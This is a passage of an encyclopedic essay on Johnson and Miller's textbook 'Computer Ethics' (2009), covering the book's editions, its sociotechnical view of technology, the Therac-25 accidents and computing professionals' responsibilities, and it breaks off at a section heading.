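# Deborah G. Johnson and Keith W. Miller's "Computer Ethics", fourth edition (2009)

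## The fourth edition and Keith Miller's part in it

*Computer Ethics: Analyzing Information Technology* (2009) is a short university textbook by the American philosopher Deborah G. Johnson, with contributions from the computer scientist Keith W. Miller. It covers computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that arise from making and using computers. Some are for individuals, such as whether it is wrong to copy a program that a friend has paid for. Others are for companies, lawmakers and professions, such as how much an employer may record about its staff, or what a programmer owes to people who will never see the code but whose safety depends on it. Johnson first published the book in 1985 and revised it in 1994 and 2001. This fourth edition is the first that Miller worked on.

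### Four editions

The name "computer ethics" is about a decade older than the book. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that the problems in his course often became more complicated once computers entered into them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Maner concluded that such problems needed their own branch of applied ethics, and gave it its name. (The mathematician Norbert Wiener had written about many of the same questions from the late 1940s on, but Maner did not know of that work.)

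Johnson was a colleague of Maner's in the philosophy department. Maner thought that computers had created wholly new ethical problems, while Johnson thought that they gave old problems "a new twist" and that familiar moral theories could deal with the results. Their disagreement began what philosophers in the field call the uniqueness debate, which Johnson continued through several editions of the textbook.

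Computer Ethics began as a set of teaching modules that Johnson prepared with a grant she won after moving to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the first major textbook in the field. The first edition mainly covered software ownership, privacy, the responsibility of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power. Johnson added other topics in the next two editions, including hacking and computer technology for people with disabilities. She also wrote two new chapters for the third edition, one on ethical behavior online and one on the Internet's social implications.

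The uniqueness debate was still prominent in that third edition. In an excerpt from it, *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson asked what computers have that "bicycles or toasters or light bulbs" lack, and whether they call for a new ethics. Her position had softened a little by then. She granted that computers had raised new specific questions, such as whether the law should protect the ownership of software. But she still held that each was a new species of an old moral issue, which for software ownership was property.

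The fourth edition appeared eight years later. Johnson signed the preface on June 16, 2008, and Pearson's page for *Computer Ethics* (2008) lists the publication date as December 24 of that year. People date the book to 2009 because that is its copyright year. Prentice Hall, part of Pearson, published the book, which has seven chapters and runs to 200 pages, including references and index.

### What Miller contributed

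The book, a library catalogue, the publisher and Miller himself all credit him as less than a full co-author. The title page lists him after the words "with contributions from", and his biographical note has "(Contributor)" after his name, while Johnson's has no such label. The Texas A&M University library's record gives Johnson as the main author and puts Miller under "Other Authors". Pearson names only Johnson at the top of its page for the book. In his own list, *Keith Miller Book Contributions and Web Collections*, Miller credits the book to "D. Johnson with K. Miller", although he joins the two names with an ampersand in the entries for their other joint work.

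The best evidence of what Miller did is Johnson's printed preface, which lists his "voice" as the first, and perhaps the most important, of the edition's new features. She writes that Miller brought his knowledge and experience to each chapter, and that they worked through the presentation of the material together. She adds that "we did disagree". As Johnson remembers it, Miller seemed at times to be "protecting the interests of computer science students and teachers", while she wanted to keep the book accessible to readers with less technical knowledge. She thought they had reached a good balance.

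Johnson's account of the collaboration is warm and gives only her side, but she is fairly specific about Miller's influence. She describes him arguing over the whole manuscript on behalf of a particular group of readers, and does not credit him with any particular chapter. Their earlier work does not show who drafted which pages, because their interests overlapped. Miller had published on the ethics of open source software and on professional ethics for programmers, both of which the fourth edition covers, and Johnson had been writing about software ownership and professional responsibility since 1985.

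Other details in the book suggest, though not conclusively, that Johnson was the main writer. In the acknowledgments she thanks the University of Virginia for a leave in the spring of 2008 and says she could not have completed the edition without it. During that leave she presented drafts of several chapters at universities in Trondheim, Norway, and Linköping, Sweden. The book normally uses "we" for its authors, but the second chapter contains the phrase "as I said earlier", which may be left over from an edition that Johnson wrote alone.

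Miller's background helps explain why she wanted him. He was a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois at Springfield, and his technical work outside ethics included the Park–Miller generator, a widely used method of generating random numbers. He was also one of the first computer scientists to teach a course in computer ethics. Johnson met him when he began teaching it, more than twenty years before the fourth edition, and she calls him a pioneer of the field. He would have known from long experience which parts of a book like this computing students find useful or vague.

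In the 1990s Miller also helped write the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice, working with Donald Gotterbarn, a leading advocate of professional ethics in computing, and others. The Association for Computing Machinery and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted the code in 1999. Gotterbarn held that computer ethics should above all be an ethics for the people who design and build systems. Johnson's textbook had a wider scope from the start, so Miller came to it from a related tradition with somewhat different priorities.

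Johnson and Miller had also worked together occasionally for more than ten years before the fourth edition of *Computer Ethics*. When Johnson and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum edited the anthology *Computers, Ethics & Social Values* in 1995, they included two papers that Miller had written with W. R. Collins. Johnson and Miller then wrote a chapter on ethical issues for a computer science handbook in 1997 and published it again in the handbook's second edition in 2004. A chapter on virtual harms that they wrote with Chuck Huff also appeared in 2004.

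### The seven chapters

Six of the seven chapters open with three short scenarios each. Some of these are invented and others are real, and nearly all end with a question, often simply whether anyone did anything wrong. In the first chapter, *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, Johnson and Miller ask why computers raise ethical questions at all, starting from an answer that the philosopher James Moor gave in 1985. The second chapter, *Ethics and Information Technology*, is a primer on moral philosophy and the only one without scenarios. It contains the three theories that readers are most likely to need later:

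- Utilitarianism is the view that everyone ought to act so as to bring about the greatest happiness for the greatest number of people.
- The categorical imperative, the central rule in Immanuel Kant's ethics, forbids treating a human being merely as a means to some end; people are always ends in themselves.
- Virtue ethics is the tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, that starts from what a good person is and which traits, such as honesty and courage, make someone good.

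Johnson and Miller use a case from medicine to show utilitarianism and Kant's rule in conflict. When kidney dialysis machines were new, hospitals had far more patients than machines, and some set up boards to choose who would be treated. The boards considered medical condition, but also age, job, number of dependents and criminal record. This reasoning was utilitarian because it aimed to get the most benefit from a scarce resource. Kant's rule supports the critics, who objected that the boards measured people by their usefulness to others and proposed a lottery that would give everyone in need the same chance.

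The theories sometimes agree. In another case, a sociologist interviews high school students about sex and promises that only she will see the raw data. She then wonders whether to let graduate assistants process it. A utilitarian would weigh the value of quick results against the harm of a leak and the loss of trust in researchers. A Kantian would say that the students took part because of the promise, so breaking it for convenience would use them merely as means. Both conclude that she must protect the students' confidentiality.

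Johnson and Miller use a method they call dialectic, rather than offering any of these theories as a formula for answers. The method is to state a moral claim, give a reason for it, test the reason on other cases, and then revise either the reason or the claim. Suppose someone holds that euthanasia is wrong because nobody should ever intentionally end a human life. That reason also applies to war and capital punishment, so a person who accepts killing in war has to qualify the principle or reconsider war.

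Johnson and Miller also recommend comparing a computer case with a similar case that has no computer in it. A hacker who copies files resembles a burglar who empties a filing cabinet, except that the hacker's victim still has the files. The comparison isolates the feature that determines whether the copying is theft, though it does not settle the question. They also warn that a vivid analogy can mislead. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford likened hackers who claim to be exposing security flaws to someone who sets fire to a shopping mall to show that its fire protection is poor. Johnson and Miller point out that, unlike most computer viruses, a fire puts lives at risk.

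The remaining chapters apply these tools. Chapter 3 is about societies that depend on information technology and three features of what people do with it: its global, many-to-many reach, the unusual conditions of identity online, and the ease of copying. Chapter 4 covers privacy and surveillance, including the argument that privacy is good for democracy as well as for the individual. Chapter 5 covers software ownership through copyright, trade secrecy and patents, and the free and open source movement, whose programmers encourage others to copy their work. Chapter 6 is about order on the Internet, which Johnson and Miller attribute to law, markets, social norms and technical architecture. Its cases include hackers, Wikipedia and censorship. Chapter 7 covers professional ethics in computing.

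### What changed from the third edition

The fourth edition added the subtitle *Analyzing Information Technology*. Johnson explains in the preface that the name "computer ethics" no longer fit the field, because people who studied it now wrote about a much broader range of technologies. She and Miller considered several replacements and made what she calls "a complicated decision" to keep "computer ethics" in chapter 1, which is about the field itself, and use "information technology" or "IT" from chapter 2 onward.

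Most of the scenarios were new as well. The third edition, Johnson's *Computer Ethics* (2001), opens with John and Mary, who share proprietary software without having read the license carefully. The fourth opens with an assault in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world of the early 1990s, where one user took control of other people's characters and made them perform sexual acts. Marc Quek Pang wrote an earlier version of that scenario for the third edition. The next scenario is about Facebook, including its short-lived Beacon feature, which announced members' online purchases to their friends and spoiled one man's plan to surprise his wife with a ring. Johnson says she and Miller had the experiences of college-age students in mind.

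Johnson and Miller rebuilt the third and sixth chapters by combining older material with new text. They also moved professional ethics to the end of the book. Johnson suggests that computer science students may want to read that chapter early, but says that it "no longer serves as the motivation for subsequent chapters". The move makes sense because the book has two audiences. Students who will never write software may well care about Facebook, but they have little reason to begin with the duties of software developers.

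The change with the widest effect was theoretical. Johnson and Miller drew on science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society affect one another. They adopted its view that a technology is a sociotechnical system, a working combination of devices with people, rules and social practices. Johnson had chaired an STS department at Rensselaer in the 1990s and was chairing another at the University of Virginia when she wrote the preface. The new approach also left less room for the old dispute with Maner. Johnson writes that the edition moves "somewhat away" from theorizing about whether computer ethics is unique, and treats its problems as part of a larger inquiry into how ethics and technology are connected.

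## How the book explains technology as a sociotechnical system

Johnson and Miller make the case for the new approach in their first chapter. They begin with the answer James Moor gave in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), which most people in the field had come to accept and which they call the standard account. They list what it leaves out and use ideas from STS to fill the gaps. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to base a whole book about computer ethics on those ideas before.

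### Moor's standard account

In the standard account, ethical questions arise when computers let people do things that nobody could do before, often with no rules about whether or how to do them. Moor calls this a policy vacuum. Johnson and Miller illustrate it with the early days of hacking. When people first stored files on large shared computers, there were no rules about who could read them. Once remote access became possible, hackers began looking through those files, and it was unclear whether this was a crime. It was not obviously theft, since the owners still had their files, or trespassing, since the hackers were nowhere near the building.

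Rules are hard to write when people disagree about what kind of thing they govern. Moor calls this a conceptual muddle. Software is the main example, because lawmakers had to decide what it was before they could decide how anyone could own it. A program looks like a written text, which suggests copyright, but it is also a process that does a job, which suggests a patent. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, usually in writing, but not the idea itself. Patent law does not let anyone own abstract ideas, laws of nature, mathematical algorithms or mental steps, yet a person could, in principle, work through a program's instructions in their head. The owner of a patent on the program might then have the right to forbid people from thinking through those steps.

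Moor added that the choice of concept can affect the facts, because it determines when two programs count as the same program. He also excluded from the field any wrongs that existing rules already cover. For example, stealing an office's computers is wrong, but existing rules cover it just as they would cover stealing typewriters.

### What the standard account leaves out

Johnson and Miller call this account insufficient rather than wrong, and they say it has guided useful work for two decades. One of their objections is that nothing in it is specific to computers. Drug testing, for example, created a policy vacuum and a conceptual muddle without involving computers. Employers had long watched people work on assembly lines, but when blood and urine tests for illegal drugs became available, it was unclear whether testing employees was more of the same or an intrusion into their private lives.

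Moor does not seem to have disagreed. In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2009), which first appeared in 2005, Moor discussed genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology alongside information technology, and urged people to think about the ethics of all of them. He treated the problem as one that new technologies share, though he did not explicitly concede the point.

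In his original article, Moor did explain what makes computers special, but the book's summary omits his explanation. He pointed to their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. Moor expected this to bring computers into institutions throughout society and create policy vacuums there. On that view, computers differ from drug tests mainly in how many vacuums they create.

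The other objections are to the emphasis on newness. An account in which ethical questions arise when a technology arrives and end when someone fills the policy vacuum leaves out most of the questions about technologies that have been around for years. Some vacuums stay unfilled, lawmakers fill others badly, and even under a good policy, a technology continues to shape what people do. Johnson and Miller also point out that many of their readers had never known a world without computers. Such readers come to a new program with expectations from older ones, and their schools and employers extend existing policies to cover it.

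The emphasis on newness also hides design, because people who think of technologies as arriving finished tend to overlook the choices that shaped them. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak assembled the first Apple computers in a garage, but they relied on electricity, Wozniak's engineering training and experience at nearby Hewlett-Packard, and a local hobby store that bought the first batch. In other circumstances, people might have had different computers. Ethicists who keep this in mind can try to influence a design before anyone uses it. Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, helped design TrackMeNot, a program that helps protect people's privacy when they search with Google.

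These objections work better against the simplified version of the standard account than against Moor's article. Moor doubted that newness made computers revolutionary, since electronic computers were already forty years old. He also divided the computer revolution into an introduction stage and a later "permeation" stage, and expected the deeper questions to come in the later one. In his example of elections, people first ask how well computers count votes. After American television networks used computers in 1984 to announce the winner of the presidential election while people in more than half the states were still voting, the question became what a fair election is.

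Moor also wrote about design. He discussed SABRE, a flight reservation program promoted by American Airlines that sometimes suggested the company's own flights when better ones were available. He noted that even an unbiased program would contain value judgments, because someone has to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many to show at once. The first chapter mentions none of this, so it exaggerates the difference between Moor's view and the book's. STS does add a general explanation of how technology and society are connected, which Moor did not try to give.

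### Three corrections from STS

Johnson and Miller admit that they are simplifying a diverse field. They summarize it as three common mistakes about technology and a better way of thinking to replace each.

The first mistake is technological determinism, which combines two claims. One is that technology develops independently of society. Johnson and Miller reject this outright, because governments, markets, wars and laws all steer what engineers work on. When the US National Science Foundation invests heavily in nanotechnology, for example, it has less money for everything else. The other claim is that a technology, once a society adopts it, determines what the society becomes. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that the stirrup led to feudalism, and some writers later expected the Internet to bring democracy to any country that adopted it. Johnson and Miller agree that technology shapes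 society, but they think "determines" is too strong, because people can push back, as Facebook's users did when they complained until the company reversed a change to the site. They prefer coshaping, the view that technology and society shape each other.

The second mistake is to think of technologies as material objects. One example is software that lets supervisors monitor employees who work on computers. The company that wrote it has to secure legal ownership, write documentation, and advertise and distribute the product. An employer who buys it has to adapt it to the kind of work and the number of employees. Supervisors have to learn what the data mean, and the employer may need a new policy and the workers' consent. The monitoring system works only once all this is done, and it consists of these arrangements as well as the code. Johnson and Miller compare the software to a rook in chess.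 Someone who doesn't know the game can measure the piece and say what it is made of, but can't understand what a rook is.

Johnson gave a similar definition in *Democracy, Technology, and Information Societies*, in which a computer system includes artifacts, social practices, relationships, institutions and also values. The third correction, to stop thinking of technology as neutral, is about values. Here the book relies on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that some technologies need particular forms of authority. A nuclear power station needs experts and a chain of command, whereas the owner of a windmill can decide alone how to run it.

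Winner's best-known example, from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, is a group of about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s, deliberately had them built that low. As Johnson and Miller retell the story, poor people from the city, largely African Americans, had no cars and could not get to the beaches because buses could not pass under the overpasses.

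Johnson and Miller add that other people have challenged this account of Moses's intentions. They think the example works anyway, since a low bridge can keep people out whether or not anyone meant it to. The sociologist Bernward Joerges makes a broader objection in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, where he calls the story itself counterfactual and "a small myth". If the bridges did not keep people from the beaches, the case shows only how a structure could exclude people. It is still a popular example, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to it before they discuss the politics of social media algorithms.

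Johnson and Miller also warn that Winner can sound like a determinist, as if the bridges alone had produced the social order. This is a little hard on Winner, who in the same essay rejects "naive technological determinism" and sees "an obvious wisdom" in looking at the social system around a technology. Johnson and Miller themselves attribute the racial bias to a combination of the bridges' height, the size of the buses, the location of the beaches and people's ideas about race. A change in any of these might have changed the result. With lower buses, the same bridges would have kept nobody out. So when they say that technology contains values, they mean that the whole system does, not just the bridges.

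### Kathy Pascal's decision

The first chapter's longest worked example comes from one of its opening scenarios. Kathy Pascal is the legal guardian of her mother, Ada, who is in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease and lives in a nursing home called Golden Oaks. An administrator suggests placing a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, a chip the size of a grain of rice, under Ada's skin. Sensors around the grounds would record Ada's location whenever she came near one. The staff could then keep her safe without confining her to her room, and could also use the tag to double-check her medical records when they gave her medicine. Kathy is sad that her mother needs this, but she sees the advantages.

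If Kathy thinks of the tag as an object, she will mostly ask whether its materials are safe. Johnson and Miller want her to ask about the rest of the system too: who will implant the tag and how, who will see the data and what they will decide based on it, and whether the detection devices are reliable. She should also compare the care her mother would get with and without the tag. Once patients have tags, managers may assign more patients to each staff member. Ada might then walk around more freely but see fewer people during her day, which Kathy could not learn by examining the chip.

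The same applies if Kathy worries that the tag is demeaning. Johnson and Miller say she will make no progress by thinking about the chip alone. Whether the tag is demeaning depends on how people treat her mother during the procedure, how the staff use the data, and whether they spend less time with her mother afterward.

Kathy may only be able to say yes or no, but the developers and the home have more options. If families keep refusing the tag because they find it demeaning, the developers may not need to change the chip. They could change the implantation procedure or the display that the staff use, or the home could train its staff differently. This is probably the most useful part of the analysis, because it identifies several things people could fix when someone objects to a device.

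Johnson and Miller do not say what Kathy should do. They admit that all these questions may seem a burden, but reply that better decisions take more factors into account. This reply is a little too easy, because Kathy has limited time and Golden Oaks may not know the answers. The approach also gives her no way to decide which questions matter most, or what to do if her mother would be safer with the tag but lonelier.

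Johnson and Miller also use the case to explain two levels of analysis. Micro-level analysis is about individuals and their choices, such as Kathy's. Macro-level analysis is about organizations or countries and their policies, such as a care facility's rules for RFID tags or the privacy laws of the European Union. The levels affect each other. A strict rule about who could see the location data might make Kathy more willing to agree, and if enough guardians refused, Golden Oaks might change its rules. They expect the system view to draw more attention to macro-level issues, but they think it also helps with individual decisions. For example, the question about staffing helps Kathy with hers.

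Sometimes a macro-level rule seems to answer a micro-level question by itself. *Computer Ethics* gives the example of saying that a hacker was wrong to break into a computer because doing so is illegal. This reasoning works only if people generally ought to obey the law, a moral claim that the law itself cannot prove.

### From description to judgment

The system view mostly adds description, and Kathy cannot learn what is right from a fuller description of Golden Oaks. Johnson and Miller accept this, and in their second chapter, *Ethics and Information Technology*, they distinguish descriptive claims, which people can check by observation, from normative claims about what is good or what someone ought to do. They promise never to use "a descriptive claim as the primary justification for a normative claim." For example, people who download music illegally often defend it by saying that everyone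 does it, but this would not make it right even if it were true.

So the ethical theories are still needed. Suppose Kathy learns that Golden Oaks plans to cut its night staff once the residents have tags. A utilitarian would weigh the residents' loneliness against the accidents that the tags prevent. A Kantian would ask whether the home wants to tag Ada for her own sake or is merely using her to save money. Both need to know about the staffing plan, but it doesn't give them a moral standard.

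The gap is even clearer with Ada's wishes. The first chapter mentions her autonomy, but none of its questions is about what she would have wanted before she became ill. Someone could describe every chip, sensor and shift at Golden Oaks without mentioning those wishes. They matter because of the moral idea that people should have a say in what happens to their bodies.

The description still matters to the judgment. Whether the tag is demeaning is a moral question, but Kathy cannot answer it without knowing how the staff will treat her mother. *Ethics and Information Technology* similarly notes that asking people why they think downloading music is okay may help identify the moral principles at issue. People can only use a moral theory to compare options that someone has thought of, and the system view is good at helping them think of more.

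### Human action and robots

Moral theories often focus on actions, so Johnson and Miller need to explain what part technology plays in them. In the third chapter, they describe technology as "the instrumentation of human action". People act by moving their bodies, and technology changes what those movements achieve. For example, someone can light up a whole building by flipping a switch. Technology also creates new kinds of action. Before the Internet, nobody could send spam or would have known what "sending spam" meant.

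Johnson and Miller expect two objections. In actor-network theory, a school of thought within STS, people and things are both "actants" because both affect what happens. Supporters of this theory are likely to think the book gives people too much prominence. Other theorists expect programs and robots to act so independently one day that people will have to treat them as moral agents, and will even have a duty not to turn them off. These theorists would object that the book ties technology too closely to people.

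Johnson and Miller give both groups much the same answer. Robots that seem to act on their own do so because people built and deployed them that way. If robots become more independent, it will be because people chose that or failed to prevent it. Technology is always "tethered" to human beings, even though people do not intend all its effects. Johnson and Miller think both groups come close to technological determinism, since both seem to treat technology as uncontrollable. They also expect worries about accountability to influence which robots people use, just as product liability law has influenced earlier technologies.

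This is a good answer to the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that they are possible, because people could freely choose to build a robot and still have obligations to it once it existed. Johnson and Miller expect the debate to continue. They call their definition a strategy for keeping the connection between technology and human activity in view. The definition is therefore partly a moral choice, since they want people to remain accountable for what their machines do.

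Johnson and Miller also acknowledge that their own definition applies to new technologies in general, a weakness they had criticized in the standard account. To explain what is distinctive about information technology, they use the chapter's three features: reach, identity and copying.

Ordinary mail reaches more places than the Internet does, so Johnson and Miller conclude that the Internet's reach matters because it is also fast, cheap and easy to use, and lets many people communicate with many others. Anonymity depends on what information other people can link to a person. A stranger who pays cash in a distant grocery store is visible to everyone there but is anonymous because nobody can link the face to a name. Paying by credit card creates that link. Johnson and Miller develop all three features mainly by looking at communication over the Internet, so the features fit Facebook much better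 than they fit Ada's tag, where only the ease of copying data clearly applies.

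## What computing professionals are responsible for

If people remain accountable for what their machines do, it matters which people are accountable. Johnson and Miller's last chapter is about those with the most technical knowledge, the people who design, build and maintain computer systems. The chapter begins with a medical machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s.

### The Therac-25 accidents

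Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, in 1983. To reduce costs, AECL reused software from two earlier models and replaced several of their hardware safety features with software. Six patients later received massive overdoses. Johnson and Miller explain that the software could get out of sync when an operator edited the settings on the screen in a particular order. The machine could then release a powerful X-ray beam even though the operator had asked for a much lower dose. A mechanical interlock in earlier models would have prevented this.

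The total of six agrees with Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the book's main source on the case, which dates the accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. The book is less reliable on the early cases. It starts with a patient in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in the summer of 1985, and lists a case that fall as the second. But Johnston's *Hamilton radiotherapy accident, 1985* (2004) places the Canadian accident in Hamilton, Ontario, on July 26. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) describes an even earlier accident, on June 3, in which a woman lost her left breast and the use of her left arm. According to the book, three of the six patients died. The Hamilton patient also died that November, but of her cancer.

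AECL could not reproduce the Canadian accident. It suspected a small switch, modified every machine, and told hospitals that they could stop checking the radiation settings by hand, but more overdoses followed.

Johnson and Miller list problems with design, testing, government regulation, accident reporting and safety analysis in the case, which they think many people oversimplified as software killing people. They direct readers to a teaching website for the details. One of its pages, *System Safety*, explains that AECL's safety analysis covered parts that might wear out but not flaws in the software's design. Operators had grown used to pressing a "proceed" key after minor error messages. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the staff might have spared one patient a second overdose if the treatment room's video monitor had been plugged in and its intercom had worked. The US Food and Drug Administration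 relied on AECL to report accidents because hospitals did not have to.

Johnson and Miller conclude that computer professionals "surely bear a great deal of responsibility" for the systems they create, however many other people take part. They give no argument for this at first, and the Therac-25 case alone does not provide one. A single programmer wrote the software, and little is known about that person's training or instructions. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The conclusion therefore depends on what professionals in general owe other people, and why.

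### The bargain behind a profession

Johnson and Miller think of a profession as a social contract. Members of an occupation promise to use their expertise to benefit society, or at least to do no harm. In return, society gives them powers that other people lack. Only doctors may prescribe drugs, for example, and police officers may use force that others may not. If the group breaks its promise, perhaps by admitting incompetent members, society can take the powers back. This is an idealized way to justify standards of behavior, and the book does not offer it as a history of how professions arose.

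Occupations with such powers are "strongly differentiated" professions. Johnson and Miller give five marks of them and compare computing with each:

| Mark | Medicine, law and similar professions | Computing in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized knowledge | Abstract and systematic; members usually need higher education to master it | Most experts have some, but it varies with the job, and many have no computing degree |
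| Autonomy | Members make their own decisions at work, and the group regulates itself | The law lets experts do nothing that others may not do; freedom at work depends on rank |
| Formal organization | One recognized body controls who may join | Many associations, none in control of entry, and they rarely expel anyone |
| Code of ethics | A public commitment to certain standards | Several similar codes, none of which binds everyone |
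| Culture of practice | Habits that serve the profession's purpose, such as an auditor's distance from clients | Hard to describe, because the jobs differ so much |

Johnson and Miller place computing near the middle of a continuum, as more of a profession than selling cars or waiting tables but less of one than medicine, law or accounting. Rules also vary widely within the field, from strict ones for the software in airplanes to hardly any for the software behind a Web page.

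Miller had recently written about the same questions with Michael Loui, an electrical engineer, in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (2007), which uses a slightly different list. Loui and Miller count systematic research as a separate mark, and where the book lists culture, they list a social good that the profession serves, such as health for medicine or justice for law, though they don't name one for computing.

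If professionals owe special duties in return for special powers, as this bargain implies, it is unclear why computing experts, who have received almost no such powers, would owe anything extra. Johnson and Miller reply that these experts have another kind of power, which they call efficacy, the ability to affect the world through their knowledge and positions. A database manager who sets the security levels for patients' records makes a decision for people who cannot read the code and may never hear about the decision. Often no outsider reviews what such experts do. Since the public depends on their work, they should take responsibility for making it safe and reliable. They also have a selfish reason to do so, because people will stop trusting computing if its systems keep failing.

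This is a good argument, but it hardly depends on the bargain. People who can seriously harm others ought to be careful even if society gives them nothing in return. Loui and Miller similarly hold that computing professionals have important obligations regardless of whether the field is a strongly differentiated profession.

The bargain is more useful for thinking about what kind of field computing should become. Johnson and Miller contrast the professional with the "gun-for-hire", who sells expertise to the highest bidder for any legal purpose. Such a person might say that clients and lawmakers should choose the goals, and that experts shouldn't impose their values on everyone else. Johnson and Miller accept that this position is coherent, but they object that the law often lags behind technology and that most customers can't tell a competent expert from a charlatan.

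### Licensing and codes of ethics

A license would give computing experts the kind of legal power that doctors have. When Johnson and Miller finished the book in 2008, Texas was the only US state that licensed software engineers. The state had introduced the license in 1998 and listed 64 holders. Only people who advertised a private software engineering practice needed one, and most software workers were employees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed licensing, while the IEEE Computer Society supported it. Critics objected that the exam suited older branches of engineering, and that nobody had settled what every software engineer should know. Other countries had gone further. Japan, for example, had given a national exam for information technology engineers since 1970.

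Johnson and Miller describe a standoff in the United States. A professional body cannot enforce its standards until it has some control over who gets which jobs, but governments have no reason to grant that control until the body shows that it will protect the public from bad practitioners.

Later events fit this description. NCEES, the council that runs licensing exams for American engineers, introduced one for software engineering in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and in February 2018 the council decided to discontinue it. NSPE (2018), the national society for professional engineers, reported that the exam had 15 first-time takers in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. The council's director of exams pointed out that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards aren't regulating the profession. FBPE's *NCEES Ending Software Engineering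 Discipline Exam*, a notice from Florida's engineering board, gives April 2019 as the end date.

Codes of ethics are easier to introduce, since a professional body can adopt one without waiting for a government. Johnson and Miller think a code is especially useful for new graduates, who otherwise learn what is normal from their first employer, good or bad. But codes are often too general to help someone in a tight spot. The ACM's code of 1992 tried to solve this by adding detailed guidelines to a set of short statements. (The ACM replaced it in 2018.)

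Loui and Miller show how a code can help with a specific case. Chris, an engineer, recommends that a company buy a program from Robin to secretly monitor its employees' Web use. Chris doesn't mention that Robin is Chris's domestic partner, and Robin wrote the program while working for another firm. Under the 1992 code, the plan conflicts with the employees' privacy, Chris has been dishonest, and the program may not be Robin's to sell. They admit that principles can conflict, as honesty and confidentiality do when someone asks a professional about an employer's unreleased product.

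### Clients and the people they leave out

In one of the chapter's opening scenarios, Leikessa Jones runs a software consulting business. A toy manufacturer hires her to design a personnel database that will hold performance evaluations, salaries and medical records. She offers several designs, all with the security features she considers necessary, but the company wants only the most basic precautions to save money. She warns that enterprising employees or outside hackers might get at the data, and the managers accept the risk. Should she refuse to build the less secure system? The same consultant appears as "Diane" in an earlier paper by Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, *A Client Opts for a Less Secure System* (1993), which applies the ACM code to decisions of this kind.

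Johnson and Miller consider three models of how professionals and clients should make decisions when one side knows far more than the other. In the agency model, the professional does what the client asks, like a stockbroker who buys the shares a customer names and offers no opinion. Under this model, Leikessa would build the cheap version. This respects what the managers know about their own business, but it wastes much of the expertise they are paying her for.

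In the paternalistic model, the client hands the decision over to the professional, as patients once did with doctors. Leikessa would put in the security she thought appropriate, without giving the company a say. Johnson and Miller prefer the fiduciary model, in which the two sides trust each other and exchange information, and the client decides with the professional's help. Under this model, Leikessa should go back to the managers, explain her worries clearly, listen to theirs, and see whether they can agree on a plan.

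This is sensible advice, but she has already explained the risks. The client keeps the final decision in the fiduciary model, so if the managers still say no, she is roughly where the agency model would have left her. Johnson and Miller do not say whether she should then turn down the work. Loui and Miller are a little firmer about professionals in general. They write that professionals should meet a client's needs in a way that is consistent with the public's welfare, so a doctor should not prescribe barbiturates just because a patient wants them.

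The toy company's employees have the most to lose, but they have no part in the decision under any of these models. Johnson and Miller discuss such people separately, as "other stakeholders". Professionals promised to protect the public, so they cannot think only about their clients. The law covers some of the dangers, but lawmakers cannot anticipate them all, and Leikessa probably understands the risks of her own system better than anyone else does. The duty is harder to apply to a programmer who writes one module of a large system and never learns who uses it. Johnson and Miller say that such programmers need a different understanding of their responsibilities from that of doctors or lawyers, but say little about what it would be.

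Loui and Miller offer a more practical idea, "software informed consent", which Miller had proposed in 1998. Developers would tell customers, in language they can understand, about a program's known faults and the chance that it has others. This would help many buyers, but it would do little in Leikessa's case, because the managers already know the risks and the employees aren't the customers.

### Loyalty and whistle-blowing

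Professionals can also come into conflict with their employers. Johnson and Miller treat employment as a contract and apply Kant's rule against using people merely as means. An employer who offers a large salary but hides that the job involves toxic substances has not let the applicant decide whether the risk is worth taking. Workers, in turn, owe honesty about their qualifications and some loyalty, without which organizations could hardly function. Some companies have asked for too much loyalty, in the book's view, by pressing employees to vote for particular candidates or not to buy competitors' products. Trade secrets are a harder case, because a firm may protect its own, but an employee who leaves also takes general knowledge and experience, which are the reason other firms want to hire that person.

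The conflict is most serious when public safety is at stake. In another scenario, Carl Adonis is helping to build a system for the US Department of Defense that will monitor radar signals and launch nuclear missiles in response. He doubts that it can reliably distinguish a small jet from a missile. He estimates that improving it would take six months, but the project is already late and over budget. His supervisor tells him to put his ideas in a memo called "Future Enhancements", for a second phase whose contract might go to another company.

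Johnson and Miller suggest that Carl may owe it to his employer to try internal channels before he goes to the client or the press. They say in the previous chapter that fixing a problem internally usually carries the least risk for everyone, including the whistle-blower. They don't say what he should do if the executives dismiss his concerns too. He would then have a strong case for telling the Defense Department, because a mistaken nuclear launch would be so terrible.

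Loui and Miller reserve whistle-blowing for serious and imminent threats to public safety. Their example is from the early 1970s, when three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, near San Francisco, found flaws in its automatic train control that could have endangered passengers. When their managers did nothing, the engineers went to a member of the board of directors, who passed their concerns to newspapers. The transit system immediately fired all three and did not rehire them even after an accident proved them right. When they sued, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court that codes of ethics had required them to act. Loui and Miller think a code allows engineers to object with the support of their whole profession, though that support did not save these engineers' jobs.

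### Sharing the blame

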